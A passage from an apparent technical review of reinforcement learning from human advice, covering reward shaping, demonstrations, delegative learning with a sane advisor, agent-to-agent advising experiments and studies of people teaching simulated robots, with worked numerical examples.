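r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The second robot's entries for s′ already contain Φ(s′), and its entry for the current action already contains Φ(s), so its ordinary update produces the same expression. Its entries for each state s therefore stay higher than the first robot's by Φ(s). Because this gap is the same for all actions in a state, and the usual policies depend only on differences between action values, the two robots choose their actions with the same probabilities. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to SARSA.

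A potential is thus equivalent to advice that the person gives once, before the robot's first step. However, the potential shifts the values in the first robot's table. The entry for the last step to the goal in the corridor approaches 11 instead of 10, and anyone who reads the table has to add Φ(s) to recover the true value.

The equivalence also means that a potential can cause any harm that an initial guess can. In the warehouse where a person stopped every trip outside, a high potential for being outside would make the robot keep heading outside.

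If the robot keeps trying everything, a bad potential only slows its learning, but the delay may be very long. Wiewiora points out that a robot looking for a goal may need time exponential in the size of the task if its initial values are too low. If they are too high and nothing in the environment is random, the time grows only polynomially, because the robot moves on to an untried action whenever one turns out worse than expected.

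Even a perfect potential can fail to help. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines the case where Φ(s) is the true optimal value of each state. Every optimal action then has a shaped reward of 0, and every other action has a negative reward. If the table starts at 0, trying an optimal action leaves its entry at 0, the same as the entry for an untried action. If the table starts slightly below 0, the entry for an optimal action rises above the others the first time the robot tries it.

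*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, because the two robots need the same sequence of experiences. This requirement is less strict than it sounds for robots that store their values in a table, since robots that choose actions with the same probabilities have the same experiences on average. It matters more for a critic network, because a designer cannot easily set the network's initial outputs state by state.

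A person often wants to recommend an action, not a state. Potentials can depend on actions as well, with F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The learned values are then too low by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the robot has to add it back before choosing. Otherwise, the potential can discourage the action the person recommended, as Brys and Taylor show in *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*. If the recommended action has a potential of 1 and everything else has 0, taking that action adds −1 to the reward.

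In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed letting people give any reward they liked while the robot learned a matching potential. They argued that the best policy would stay the same if this potential started at 0. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof. The learned values are off by the current potential, which keeps changing, rather than by the initial one.

In a test on a two-by-two grid, an advisor rewarded moves away from the goal, and the robot never settled on the best route, even when it explored more. Adding the current potential back fixed this, but good advice then slowed learning. The robot had received its rewards under earlier potentials and was correcting them with a later one, and this mismatch penalised the recommended actions.

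### Three uses of a demonstration

Suppose a robot starts each attempt at a fork. A person has demonstrated one route, which gives a reward of 5, but has never taken the other, a shortcut with a reward of 8. The designer can use the demonstration to set initial values, add it to the robot's data, or penalise the robot for departing from it.

**Initial values.** The designer enters 5 for the demonstrated route and leaves the shortcut at 0, so the robot begins by copying the person. With a learning rate of 0.3, its first three tries of the shortcut raise that entry to 2.4, 4.1 and 5.3, and from then on it prefers the shortcut. If it picks at random 10% of the time, it tries the shortcut on one attempt in 20 and needs about 60 attempts on average to switch, whereas a robot that never picks at random would follow the person's route forever.

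Learning therefore reaches the same end point as long as the robot keeps trying every action in every state. The demonstration can be short and cover only a few states, because it supplies a first guess that the robot improves through its own experience. For tasks with continuous states, Brys and Taylor describe a potential with a bump around each demonstrated state-action pair, so the robot starts out inclined to do what the person did in similar situations.

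Brys and Taylor also reproduce results from a 2011 experiment by Taylor, Suay and Chernova in which demonstrations mainly sped up learning. In Keepaway, a simulated soccer game, one team tries to keep the ball from the other. A person demonstrated 20 episodes, lasting less than three minutes in all, and a program condensed them into four if-then rules. Three SARSA learners, each biased by these rules in a different way, learned to keep the ball for 14 seconds after 7.9 to 10.1 simulated hours, while a learner without the rules needed 13.5.

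After 30 hours, which the researchers considered enough for learning to converge, the three averaged between 15.1 and 16.0 seconds, compared with 14.3 seconds for the learner without rules. Only the best of the three was significantly better than that learner. All four outperformed the person.

**Extra transitions.** The designer can also treat the recording as experience and update the table from each recorded state, action, reward and next state. With Q-learning, these updates push the entries towards the same values as the robot's own experience would. With SARSA, they push each entry towards what the action is worth if the robot then acts as the person did.

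A recording alone rarely covers enough. At the fork, it contains nothing about the shortcut, so the shortcut's entry keeps its initial value. If that value was 0, the robot copies the person, and if it was 10, the robot takes a route that nobody has tested. The robot has to fill these gaps by practising. The one exception is when nothing in the environment is random and the initial values are too low, in which case a recording of the best route is enough to learn that route.

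Recordings can be unrepresentative as well as incomplete. Suppose a risky route gives a reward of 1 when it succeeds, which happens 80% of the time, and 0 when it fails, while a safe route always gives 0.85. The person deletes failed attempts, so every recording of the risky route shows a success. If half of the updates to the risky route's entry come from the recordings, the entry settles around 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and the robot chooses that route.

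Further practice doesn't correct this bias unless the recordings make up a smaller share of the updates over time. HIL-SERL, the system by Luo and colleagues, keeps drawing half of each batch from its demonstration buffer, so such a bias may not fade.

The benefit can still be large. Brys and Taylor describe a 2002 experiment by Smart and Kaelbling, who steered a robot past an obstacle with a joystick while it learned from the recorded transitions. After 15 runs it could reach the goal by itself, and the whole training took about two hours. In a simulation without demonstrations or obstacles, a robot that started three metres away and pointed straight at the goal reached it within a simulated week in only 18.7% of runs. Both robots might eventually learn the same behaviour in theory, but in most of the unaided runs the robot did not find the reward in that week.

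The designer can impose a lasting penalty by subtracting points whenever the robot departs from what the person did. With a penalty of 4, the shortcut is worth 8 − 4 = 4, less than the demonstrated route's 5, so the robot prefers the demonstrated route no matter how often it tries both. With a penalty of 2, the shortcut is worth 6, and the robot takes it. The robot's final behaviour moves towards the demonstrator's whenever the penalty exceeds the advantage of doing something else, which here is 3 points. A penalty applied at every step adds up, so 0.5 per step would be enough to rule out an eight-step shortcut.

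Collecting demonstrations in more states does not help in this case, because it only extends the penalty to more situations. The penalty is harmless if the person always acts optimally, because the best policy then never incurs it.

To remove the pull, the designer can let the person's influence fade. Behboudian and colleagues propose a method in which the robot keeps two tables, one for the task reward and one for the advice it expects to receive. It picks the action with the highest value of

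Q(s, a) + ξ A(s, a)

where A is the advice table and ξ falls steadily from 1 to 0. The task table never includes the advice, so once ξ reaches 0 the robot is an ordinary learner again. In their experiments, it found the best route despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice.

But they also tuned how quickly ξ falls. In the two-by-two grid, the best setting was 5 episodes for the bad advisor and 50 for the good one, so a designer who does not know how good the advice is has to guess the setting.

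### An advisor who only has to avoid disasters

All of these methods rely on the robot learning by trial and error, which is impossible if one mistake can destroy it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that has two actions. Action a earns a reward of 1 each time. Action b leads to a trap, a state where the robot earns 0 forever, whatever it does. In a second possible world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. A robot that does not know which world it is in cannot find out safely, so no algorithm does well in both.

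Most proofs about regret avoid the problem of traps by either assuming that there are none or dividing time into episodes and not counting the lasting damage from earlier ones. Algorithms with the second kind of proof explore at random, so they eventually fall into every trap they come across.

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, lets the robot ask for help instead. At each step, it either acts or delegates the step to an advisor, and then sees what the advisor did and what happened. The advisor can be quite poor, but has to be "ε-sane", which means two things:

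- The advisor never takes a catastrophic action, one that costs a fixed share of all future reward however far ahead the robot looks.
- In every state, the advisor takes a nearly optimal action with a probability greater than ε, which may be small.

A catastrophe differs from an ordinary mistake because it is irreversible. A detour that wastes 100 steps takes up 10% of a 1,000-step run but only 0.01% of a million-step run, while falling into a trap at the start wastes the whole run, whatever its length.

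The robot also needs a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it, and one of them has to be true. In the 2019 version, the algorithm then goes through these steps:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random, with likelier ones drawn more often, and plans the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never does anything catastrophic. If not, the robot delegates.
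3. It updates the probabilities after each observation and deletes hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

Adding a third action to the two-world example, a safe one that earns 0.1, shows how this works with a weak advisor. The advisor takes the safe action 95% of the time and the good action only 5%. At first, the robot cannot tell whether a or b is the trap, so it delegates every step. After 20 steps on average, the advisor takes a. This rules out the world in which a is the trap, so the robot takes a from then on and earns 1 per step, whereas the advisor alone would average 0.145.

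The theorem bounds the robot's regret. Let EU\* be the expected reward of the best policy and EU the robot's, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then

EU\* − EU = O((1 − γ)^(1/4))

As the robot looks further ahead, the share of reward it loses shrinks at least as fast as the fourth root of 1 − γ. The horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so making it 10,000 times as long divides the bound on this share by 10. With high probability, the number of delegations grows no faster than (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so the same change multiplies the bound on delegations by 10. Limiting delegations matters because a robot that always delegated would be safe but might never do better than its advisor.

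The advisor's skill has a modest effect on the regret bound. For a long enough horizon, if the advisor takes the best action one time in 1,000 instead of one time in 10, the regret bound rises by a factor of about 3 at most, although the bound on delegations may rise about 30-fold. The number of hypotheses has a larger effect. Multiplying it by 100 raises the regret bound more than a thousandfold, which makes the result hard to apply to a robot that uses cameras to work at a cluttered table.

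In a comment below the post, Michael Cohen objected that the theorem seems to apply only to ergodic environments, in which the robot can get from any state to any other. Such environments have no traps, so this restriction would make the result pointless. Cohen quoted a line from one of the proofs that assumes all states are reachable from the initial state and discards any that aren't, and said this could leave a single state. The post's page shows no reply.

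The objection appears to confuse reachability from the start with ergodicity. A trap is reachable from the start, so the proof keeps it, even though the robot can't get back out. The proof discards only states the robot could never enter, which make no difference to what it can earn. The two-world example satisfies the assumption but is not ergodic.

The assumption about the advisor is a more serious limitation. Kosoy extends the theorem to "corrupt" states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward is reliable, but assumes that the advisor never leads the robot into one. The post calls this assumption unrealistic for humans, because the advisor must already be able to avoid any catastrophe.

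Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning holds even if the operator always steers the robot the wrong way, but it requires the robot to keep trying every action. Kosoy's robot doesn't have to try dangerous actions because it relies entirely on the advisor to identify them. Suppose an action leads to a trap one time in ten, and a tired advisor takes it once and avoids the trap. The robot then deletes every hypothesis in which that action is catastrophic, because a sane advisor would not have taken it. If any hypotheses remain, the action is safe under all of them, and the robot may repeat it until it falls into the trap.

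## Simulations in which one trained agent advises another

Kosoy's theorem relies on an advisor that never makes a catastrophic mistake, but ordinary advisors make mistakes of all sizes. The harm from these mistakes is easiest to measure in simulation, where a researcher can program an advisor to be wrong a fixed share of the time, such as 20%. In most of these experiments, one agent learns a task alone and then advises a new learner on the same task. On some steps, the advisor's recommended action replaces the learner's own.

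### The best performer was not the best advisor

Cruz and colleagues used the table-wiping task to study what makes a good advisor. They trained 100 SARSA agents for 3,000 attempts each, without advice.

An agent can clean the table by a shorter route with 23 states or a longer one with 31. Some agents nearly always took the shorter route ("specialist-A"), some nearly always took the longer one ("specialist-B"), and some used both about equally ("polymath"). The researchers picked one agent of each kind as a candidate advisor.

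| Candidate | Total reward in training | Average visits per state | Spread of visits (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist-A | 333.15 | 1,121 | 1,570.75 |
| Specialist-B | −535.18 | 1,561 | 1,628.70 |
| Polymath | −12.82 | 1,308 | 947.96 |

Specialist-A earned the most reward but never visited some states. In a heat map of its value table, the region for those states is a single colour, so no action stands out as better than the others. Specialist-B's table has a similar gap, while the polymath's table shows clear preferences in the same regions.

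These gaps matter because a beginner makes random moves and lands in states that a specialist has learned to avoid, where the specialist's advice is little better than a guess.

Specialist-A and the polymath then each advised 100 new learners on a quarter of their steps. Learners advised by specialist-A improved slightly faster than learners without advice, but after about 400 attempts the two groups earned similar rewards. Learners advised by the polymath improved faster and reached a higher reward. They also resembled each other more in how often they visited each state.

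Cruz and colleagues therefore suggest choosing as the advisor the agent whose number of visits varies least from state to state. The evidence for this rule is thin, since it comes from one agent of each kind, and specialist-B never taught. Using 100 learners averages out differences between learners but not between advisors, so this polymath may have been a good teacher for some other reason. An agent could also visit all the states evenly and learn little from them.

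Other work supports the weaker claim that an advisor's average score alone is not enough to judge it. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) found that the variability of an advisor's score, relative to its average, was important for choosing an advisor for the video game Pac-Man.

Learners that choose their own advisor can make odd choices. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) let learners in a grid world pick among five advisors according to the reward each had accumulated. The learners chose the advisor with the lowest goal reward 93% of the time. Mesto and Cruz attribute this to that advisor's small step penalty of −0.05, which kept its total high while the learner was still failing. But learners rarely chose another advisor that had a step penalty of only −0.01 and twice the goal reward. The advisors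 had also trained from different starting squares and with different amounts of exploration, so the experiment does not show why learners preferred the one they did.

More agreement between advisors does not necessarily help the learner. In *The Consensus Paradox* (Mesto and Cruz, 2026), four expert advisors guided a learner in a grid world where the goal kept moving. The learner succeeded in 32.3% of attempts with the voting method that produced the most agreement, slightly less than the 34.5% with an advisor picked at random. Weighting votes by confidence favoured advisors whose expertise was out of date.

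### Correct advice matters more than frequent advice

Cruz and colleagues also varied the consistency of the advice (how often it is right), its frequency (the share of steps on which the advisor makes a recommendation), and the learner's *obedience* (the probability that it follows a recommendation). A learner with an obedience of 0 learns alone.

The consistency of the advice had by far the largest effect. With perfectly consistent advice on a quarter of the steps, even learners that followed a quarter of it did much better than learners without advice. With a consistency of 0.75, learners did not do significantly better than those without advice, and more frequent advice slightly lowered their reward.

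When advice was poor, less obedient learners did better, even though they ignored recommendations at random and so discarded good and bad ones in the same proportion. Ignoring three recommendations in four has the same effect as having an advisor that gives advice a quarter as often.

Learners' performance improved sharply over a narrow range of advisor consistency. At a consistency of 0.8, they performed about as well as learners without advice, and at 0.95 they performed about as well as learners whose advice was always right. That increase in consistency cuts the share of wrong recommendations from 20% to 5%.

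Mistakes also accumulate over an attempt. Suppose an attempt takes 23 steps, one for each state on the shorter route, and the learner always obeys. If advice comes on 25% of steps and errors are independent, the chance of getting through without any wrong advice is

(1 − 0.25 × (1 − consistency))²³

This gives 23% at a consistency of 0.75, 31% at 0.8 and 75% at 0.95. A perfect attempt needs only 13 moves under the task's rules, which raises the figures to 43%, 51% and 85%. Some wrong moves delay the agent by only a step or two, but others end the attempt with a reward of −1.

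Advice can even make a fully trained learner worse. The learner still picks a random action 10% of the time, so if one of the seven actions is right in each state, it makes a wrong move on 0.1 × 6/7 = 8.6% of steps. An advisor that chooses the action on a quarter of the steps prevents some of these errors but adds its own.

| Consistency of advice | Chance of no wrong advice in 23 steps | Wrong moves by a trained learner |
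|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 23% | 12.7% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 11.4% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 8.9% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 6.4% |
| (no advisor) | – | 8.6% |

Once the learner is trained, advice with a consistency of about 0.91 neither helps nor hurts, however often it is given. Below that, more advice leads to more wrong moves, which fits the slight decline that Cruz and colleagues saw at 0.75. For a beginner, though, advice that is right 80% of the time is far better than guessing among seven actions. Such advice probably helps at first and hurts later, which may be why the overall result was close to learning alone.

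The same arithmetic applies to an advisor that is still exploring. Suppose its value table is perfect but it recommends a random action 10% of the time. Its consistency is 1 − 0.1 × 6/7, or about 0.91, so it makes as many mistakes as the trained learner and can no longer improve the learner's performance. With 30% random recommendations, its consistency falls to 0.74. A designer who controls the advisor can easily fix this by making it always recommend the action with the highest value in its table, even if it explores when practising by itself.

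A partly trained advisor also has errors in its table. These do more harm than random errors because the advisor recommends the same wrong action every time the learner reaches an affected state.

### Reward earned while the advisor is present

The learners in the table-wiping experiment received advice the whole time the researchers were counting their rewards. A higher reward could therefore mean that the learner had a better policy, or just that the advisor was still choosing a quarter of its actions. Since these were SARSA learners, their value estimates may also have come to depend on the advisor. Testing the learners without the advisor would have separated these explanations.

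The published reward curves for advised learners cover 500 attempts, so they are better evidence of how fast the learners improve than of how well they eventually perform. The task is also small enough for an agent to visit every state hundreds of times. In a larger task, even a polymath would have gaps in its experience.

In another experiment, Mesto and Cruz tested the frequency and consistency of advice in a grid world whose goal moved every 10 attempts. Five advisors had each learned to reach one of the five goals, and the learner always consulted the one trained for the current goal. Wrong advice was the worst action in the advisor's table. The researchers ran each of 25 combinations of frequency and consistency 50 times.

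| Frequency | Consistency | Average reward | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| no advisor | – | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 9.23 | 85.0% |

Consistency again mattered more than frequency, accounting for 31% of the variation in reward compared with 21%. Mesto and Cruz report a sharp threshold at about 0.6 for both. They tested values 0.2 apart, so the threshold could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

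One would expect a consistency threshold in that range. Suppose the learner always follows advice, and that a right move takes it one square closer to the goal and the worst move takes it one square further away. Its average progress per step is then 2 × consistency − 1, so it moves 0.2 squares toward the goal at a consistency of 0.6 and 0.2 squares away from it at 0.4.

The table-wiping learners needed much more reliable advice to benefit than the grid learners did. A wrong move on the table may end the attempt, while one in the grid only wastes time. Grid learners without advice also did very badly, so it was easier for advice to improve on their results. The minimum consistency that advice needs in one task is therefore a poor guide to what it needs in another.

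The best result in the grid, a reward of 9.23, also provides little evidence about learning. An advisor was available at every step, so the learner never chose an action itself, and the reward measures the advisor's ability to reach the goal.

### Advice that runs out

A limited supply of advice makes the results easier to interpret, since the learner eventually has to act alone. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied how an advisor should spend a fixed number of recommendations. They compared four strategies:

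- **Early advising** spends the whole budget on the first states the learner meets.
- **Importance advising** saves it for states where the choice of action matters most.
- **Mistake correcting** also requires the learner to announce its next action, and spends advice only when that action is wrong.
- **Predictive advising** replaces the announcement with a prediction based on the learner's past behaviour.

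They measure the importance of a state as the gap between the highest and lowest action values in the advisor's table. If the best action is worth 0.8 and the worst 0.7, the importance is 0.1, and the advisor can stay silent. If the worst action instead ends the attempt and is worth −1, the importance is 1.8. This rule would also tend to keep specialist-A silent in its blank region, where all the values are similar. It would fail if the values in unvisited states differed, for example because they were initialized randomly.

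In simulations of Pac-Man and of an underpowered car climbing a hill, the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the advisor gave it. The advisor had difficulty predicting what the learner would do. In the car task, it correctly predicted which of three actions the learner would take only about 50% of the time at best, compared with 33% for guessing.

Torrey and Taylor also found that the learner's initial values affect how much it gains from advice. A learner with low initial values repeats good advice sooner, because high values lead it to explore untried actions before returning to the recommended one. Cruz and colleagues started their tables with random values between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5, while the first move of a perfect attempt is worth only about 0.2. Their learners may therefore have been slow to repeat good advice.

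A limited advice budget should change only how fast an agent learns, provided the agent uses a value table and keeps exploring. A robot-arm simulation showed that this change in speed can be large.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm to sort six objects by shape and colour onto two tables. Each learner received camera images and estimated action values with a neural network. Before training, it filled its replay buffer with 1,000 steps of experience. The actions in these steps were random, except that a trained agent or a person chose the last 100 for learners that received advice.

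The advice then stopped, and the learner practised for 300 attempts.

| Source of the 100 steps | Total reward over 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 369.9 |
| Trained agent | 606.7 |
| Person | 589.6 |

A perfect attempt earned 3 points, so the trained agent's advice was worth about as much as 79 perfect attempts. Sorting all six objects takes at least 18 actions, so the 100 steps could contain at most five complete demonstrations. Those steps made up a tenth of the initial buffer, and therefore about 13 of the 128 transitions in each of the first training batches.

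By the end, learners with and without advice earned similar rewards per attempt, which suggests that advice changed the speed of learning but not its result, at least in this task. One person gave wrong advice at first, and that learner initially earned less, but its total reward of 561.4 was still more than double the 266.1 of the unadvised learner shown for comparison. The hundred steps of imperfect advice were a small part of the experience from 300 attempts, and the learner could correct them through practice.

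### Weighing advice by its reliability

A learner can also use unreliable advice without obeying it. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced a method called Advise, which treats each "right" or "wrong" from a person as evidence about whether an action is the best one. Let C be the consistency of the feedback and Δ the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in a given state. The probability that the action is right is then

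C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If an action has three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the formula gives 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 0.98 when C = 0.8. When C = 0.55, it gives 0.166 / (0.166 + 0.091) = 0.65, so the same labels are much weaker evidence that the action is right. At C = 0.5, the labels are no better than coin flips, and the result is always 0.5.

By the same formula, the learner needs many more labels when feedback is less reliable. At C = 0.55, it needs a lead of 21 labels to reach 98%. This takes about 210 labels on average, because "right" labels for a correct action outnumber "wrong" ones by only 10 in every 100. At C = 0.8, it needs a lead of three, which takes about five labels.

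Advise assumes that only one action can be best in each state, so evidence for one action also counts against the others. It combines all the labels for a state into a policy. Policy shaping multiplies that policy by the learner's own, so the learner's experience can outweigh a few bad labels.

Griffith and colleagues used a simulated teacher to test Advise in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, a game about crossing a road. They compared it with several methods, including one that adds the teacher's feedback to the reward. The scores below are gains over a learner without feedback during the first 300 attempts, as a fraction of the highest possible reward.

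| Feedback | Advise, Pac-Man | Advise, Frogger | Added reward, Pac-Man | Added reward, Frogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, always right | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 10% of steps, always right | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.47 | 0.00 |
| Every step, 55% right | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Half of steps, 80% right | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Advise helped somewhat even when 45% of the labels were wrong, and it never did much worse than learning without feedback. Adding the feedback to the reward sometimes made the learner loop endlessly, like the robot in the corridor.

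How often feedback was given mattered more here than in the table-wiping task, since correct feedback on 10% of steps hardly helped. This may be because a label rates only the action the learner has just taken, while a recommendation identifies the best available action.

These tests favoured Advise in two ways. The learner knew the true value of C. Advise also assumes that each state has only one best action, so where a state had several, the researchers subtracted 10 points for all but one of them.

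In another test, the true value of C was 0.8. A learner that assumed 0.55 made almost no use of the feedback. A learner that assumed 1 learned faster in both games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare. If a learner assumes C is exactly 1, a single "wrong" label gives an action a probability of zero, and the learner won't try it again unless later labels cancel the first.

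A harder problem is that the formula treats mistakes as independent. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the right answer and that errors in communicating it are random. Specialist-A, however, may recommend the same wrong action each time the learner reaches a certain state. If the learner counts each recommendation as a "right" label, then at C = 0.8 it will give that action a 98% probability of being right after three visits, and more advice will raise the probability further. A separate C for each state would help, but the learner would need a way to estimate it.

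### Advice that the learner stores

In most of these experiments, the learner uses a recommendation once and then discards it, so the advisor has to repeat the advice whenever the learner returns to the same state. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner store advice and reuse it. The advice can also be a rule that covers many states, such as turning right whenever there is an obstacle on the left. Storing advice improved the learner's performance and reduced its interactions with the advisor.

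Wrong advice is more serious when the learner stores it than when it uses it once. Suppose the learner keeps the first recommendation it receives in each of the 23 states on the shorter route and always follows it. At a consistency of 0.95, the chance that all 23 are right is 31%, and at 0.8 it is 0.6%. Most learners would therefore repeat a mistake forever in at least one state. Bignold and colleagues point out that a learner can't identify the bad advice without already knowing the solution, so they make the learner rely less on all stored advice over time.

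In *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2021), the learner started with an 80% chance of reusing stored advice, and this chance fell by 5% per step. If each step multiplies the chance by 0.95, it halves in about 14 steps and falls below 1% after 86. The main test was cart-pole, a simulated task in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright.

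An advisor that advised on 47% of steps and was right 95% of the time helped learners. Those that stored its advice reached their final level about 100 attempts earlier than those that did not. Learners did worse with an advisor that advised on 24% of steps and was right 47% of the time than with no advisor, whether or not they stored the advice. The task had only two actions, so this advisor was right slightly less often than random choice would be. Each result comes from only five runs.

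Cart-pole has continuous states, so a learner almost never meets exactly the same one twice. Nguyen and colleagues therefore grouped similar states and stored one recommendation for each group. They used three groups for cart-pole and four for a simulated robot navigating by camera images. Advice that is correct for one state can be wrong for another in the same group. If a group in the table-wiping task included states with the cup on the left and on the right, the recommendation to clean might be right in some of them and end the attempt in others.

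In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) replaced the groups with a neural network that compares recent sequences of states. They tested it on several tasks, including a simulated four-legged robot with eight motor controls. The older method produced only two groups for this robot. The advisor advised on half of the steps.

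The new method sped up early learning, although Liang and Cruz note that some of the gain may come from training the network on the advisor's actions beforehand. When they let the learner reuse advice in less similar states, it learned faster at first but later failed to settle on a good policy, because it applied the advisor's always-correct advice in states where it didn't fit. The method also remained sensitive to wrong advice when they lowered the advisor's consistency to 0.9. Liang and Cruz suggest making stored advice fade faster as training progresses, so that the learner relies more on its own policy.

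## Studies of people teaching robots

In most of the simulations, the advisor made random errors at a rate the researcher chose, but people's errors follow patterns. People praise more than they scold, react late, judge a learner by how it behaved earlier, and use buttons for purposes the designer never intended. An algorithm designed for random errors can therefore learn the wrong thing even from a careful teacher.

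### Rewards meant as guidance

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to train Sophie, the simulated agent that bakes a cake. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, and Sophie used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.75. At any moment, a person could send a reward between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about that object. The instructions described both kinds of reward as feedback. Participants earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could do alone afterwards, and all but one succeeded in teaching Sophie the task.

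Many people used the rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. Eight of them gave fewer than half of their object rewards for the object Sophie had just used. Fifteen people rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. No correct sequence of steps includes using an empty bowl there, so the reward only makes sense as a hint to pick it up.

Q-learning cannot interpret such a hint. If Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf and the person praises the bowl with a reward of 1, the algorithm credits putting down the spoon. With Sophie's learning rate of 0.3, the value of that action rises from 0 to 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl does not change.

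The researchers then added a separate button for guidance. A left click still sent a reward, but a right click on an object before Sophie acted led the algorithm to choose an action involving that object. Like action advice, this guidance narrows the choice of action without changing the value update. In a companion paper from the same year, Thomaz and Breazeal compared a second group of players, who had the new button, with players who did not. The second group needed about half as many attempts and 55% fewer actions, and had 38% fewer failed attempts. Guidance therefore made training faster, but the comparison does not show whether it changed what Sophie had learned by the end, because people trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary.

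The first study also found that 69.8% of rewards were positive. Most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that others may have stopped scolding because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

People also changed how they taught as training went on. They gave more rewards per action because they noticed that their feedback helped even when Sophie did not respond immediately. Many stopped using object rewards after correctly working out that these had no special effect.

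### Praise that depends on the learner's habits

Other researchers had seen people give less feedback as training went on. The teachers may have been tired, or may have stopped commenting on behaviour they had come to expect. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested the second explanation in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by showing people the same action from learners with different histories.

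Participants recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. They rated every step on a scale from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, each person saw a dog that crossed the green squares, one that took a safe detour, or one that took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Median rating of the detour's first step | Mean rating |
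|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 24 | 9.8 |
| Took the detour | −23.5 | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −18 | −10.8 |

People whose dog had been behaving badly praised the detour, while the others criticized it. Tiredness cannot explain this difference, because all three groups had rated the same number of rounds.

A learner that treats such ratings as ordinary reward will unlearn good behaviour. Suppose a dog treats each route as a single action, starts all values at 0, uses a learning rate of 0.3, and takes the highest-valued route except for an occasional random choice.

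- The dog has been crossing the green squares. It tries the detour, and the person gives a reward of 1 on the first two tries. The detour's value rises to 0.3 and then 0.51.
- By chance, the dog tries the short route. The person is delighted and gives a reward of 2 three times in a row. The short route's value rises to 0.6, 1.02 and 1.31.
- The person now expects the short route and gives no more rewards for it. Its value falls to 0.92, 0.64 and 0.45.

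The detour now has the higher value, 0.51, so the dog goes back to it. The person meant their silence as a sign to carry on, but the algorithm counted it as a reward of 0. Scolding the dog for taking the detour would send it back to the short route, whose value would keep falling until the praise resumed.

### COACH and TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than what the learner does on average:

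A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average of the action values in state s, weighted by how often the current policy chooses each action. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 5 and the short route 8. The advantage of each route then depends on how often the dog currently takes each one.

| What the dog always does | Advantage of crossing | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the short route |
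|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Takes the detour | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| Takes the short route | −8 | −3 | 0 |

A dog that always crosses deserves praise for taking the detour, but one that knows the short route deserves criticism for it. Once the dog always takes the short route, its owner gives neither praise nor criticism for it, like the silent teacher in the example.

The ratings only partly fit this account. If it were fully correct, people whose dog had already taken the detour twice should have rated the third detour at about 0, but their median rating was −23.5. They may have been comparing the dog's route with the best route as well as with its past behavior. The experiment shows that people's feedback depends on the learner's policy, but it doesn't show that they estimate advantages accurately.

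The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic method, the critic's errors serve as estimates of the advantage, and the actor uses them to adjust the policy. COACH has no critic and uses the person's feedback, f, in its place:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

The policy's parameters are θ, and ∇π(a | s) is the direction to change them to make action a more likely. Dividing by π(a | s) compensates for frequent actions receiving feedback more often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum. It still does if the person is too harsh or too generous by the same amount for every action in a state, because on average only differences between actions matter.

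On a robot that acts many times a second, a person cannot rate each action. The real-time version therefore works as follows:

1. The robot chooses an action at random, using the probabilities in its policy.
2. It computes the change that would make that action more likely and adds it to a running total called an eligibility trace, in which older actions gradually fade.
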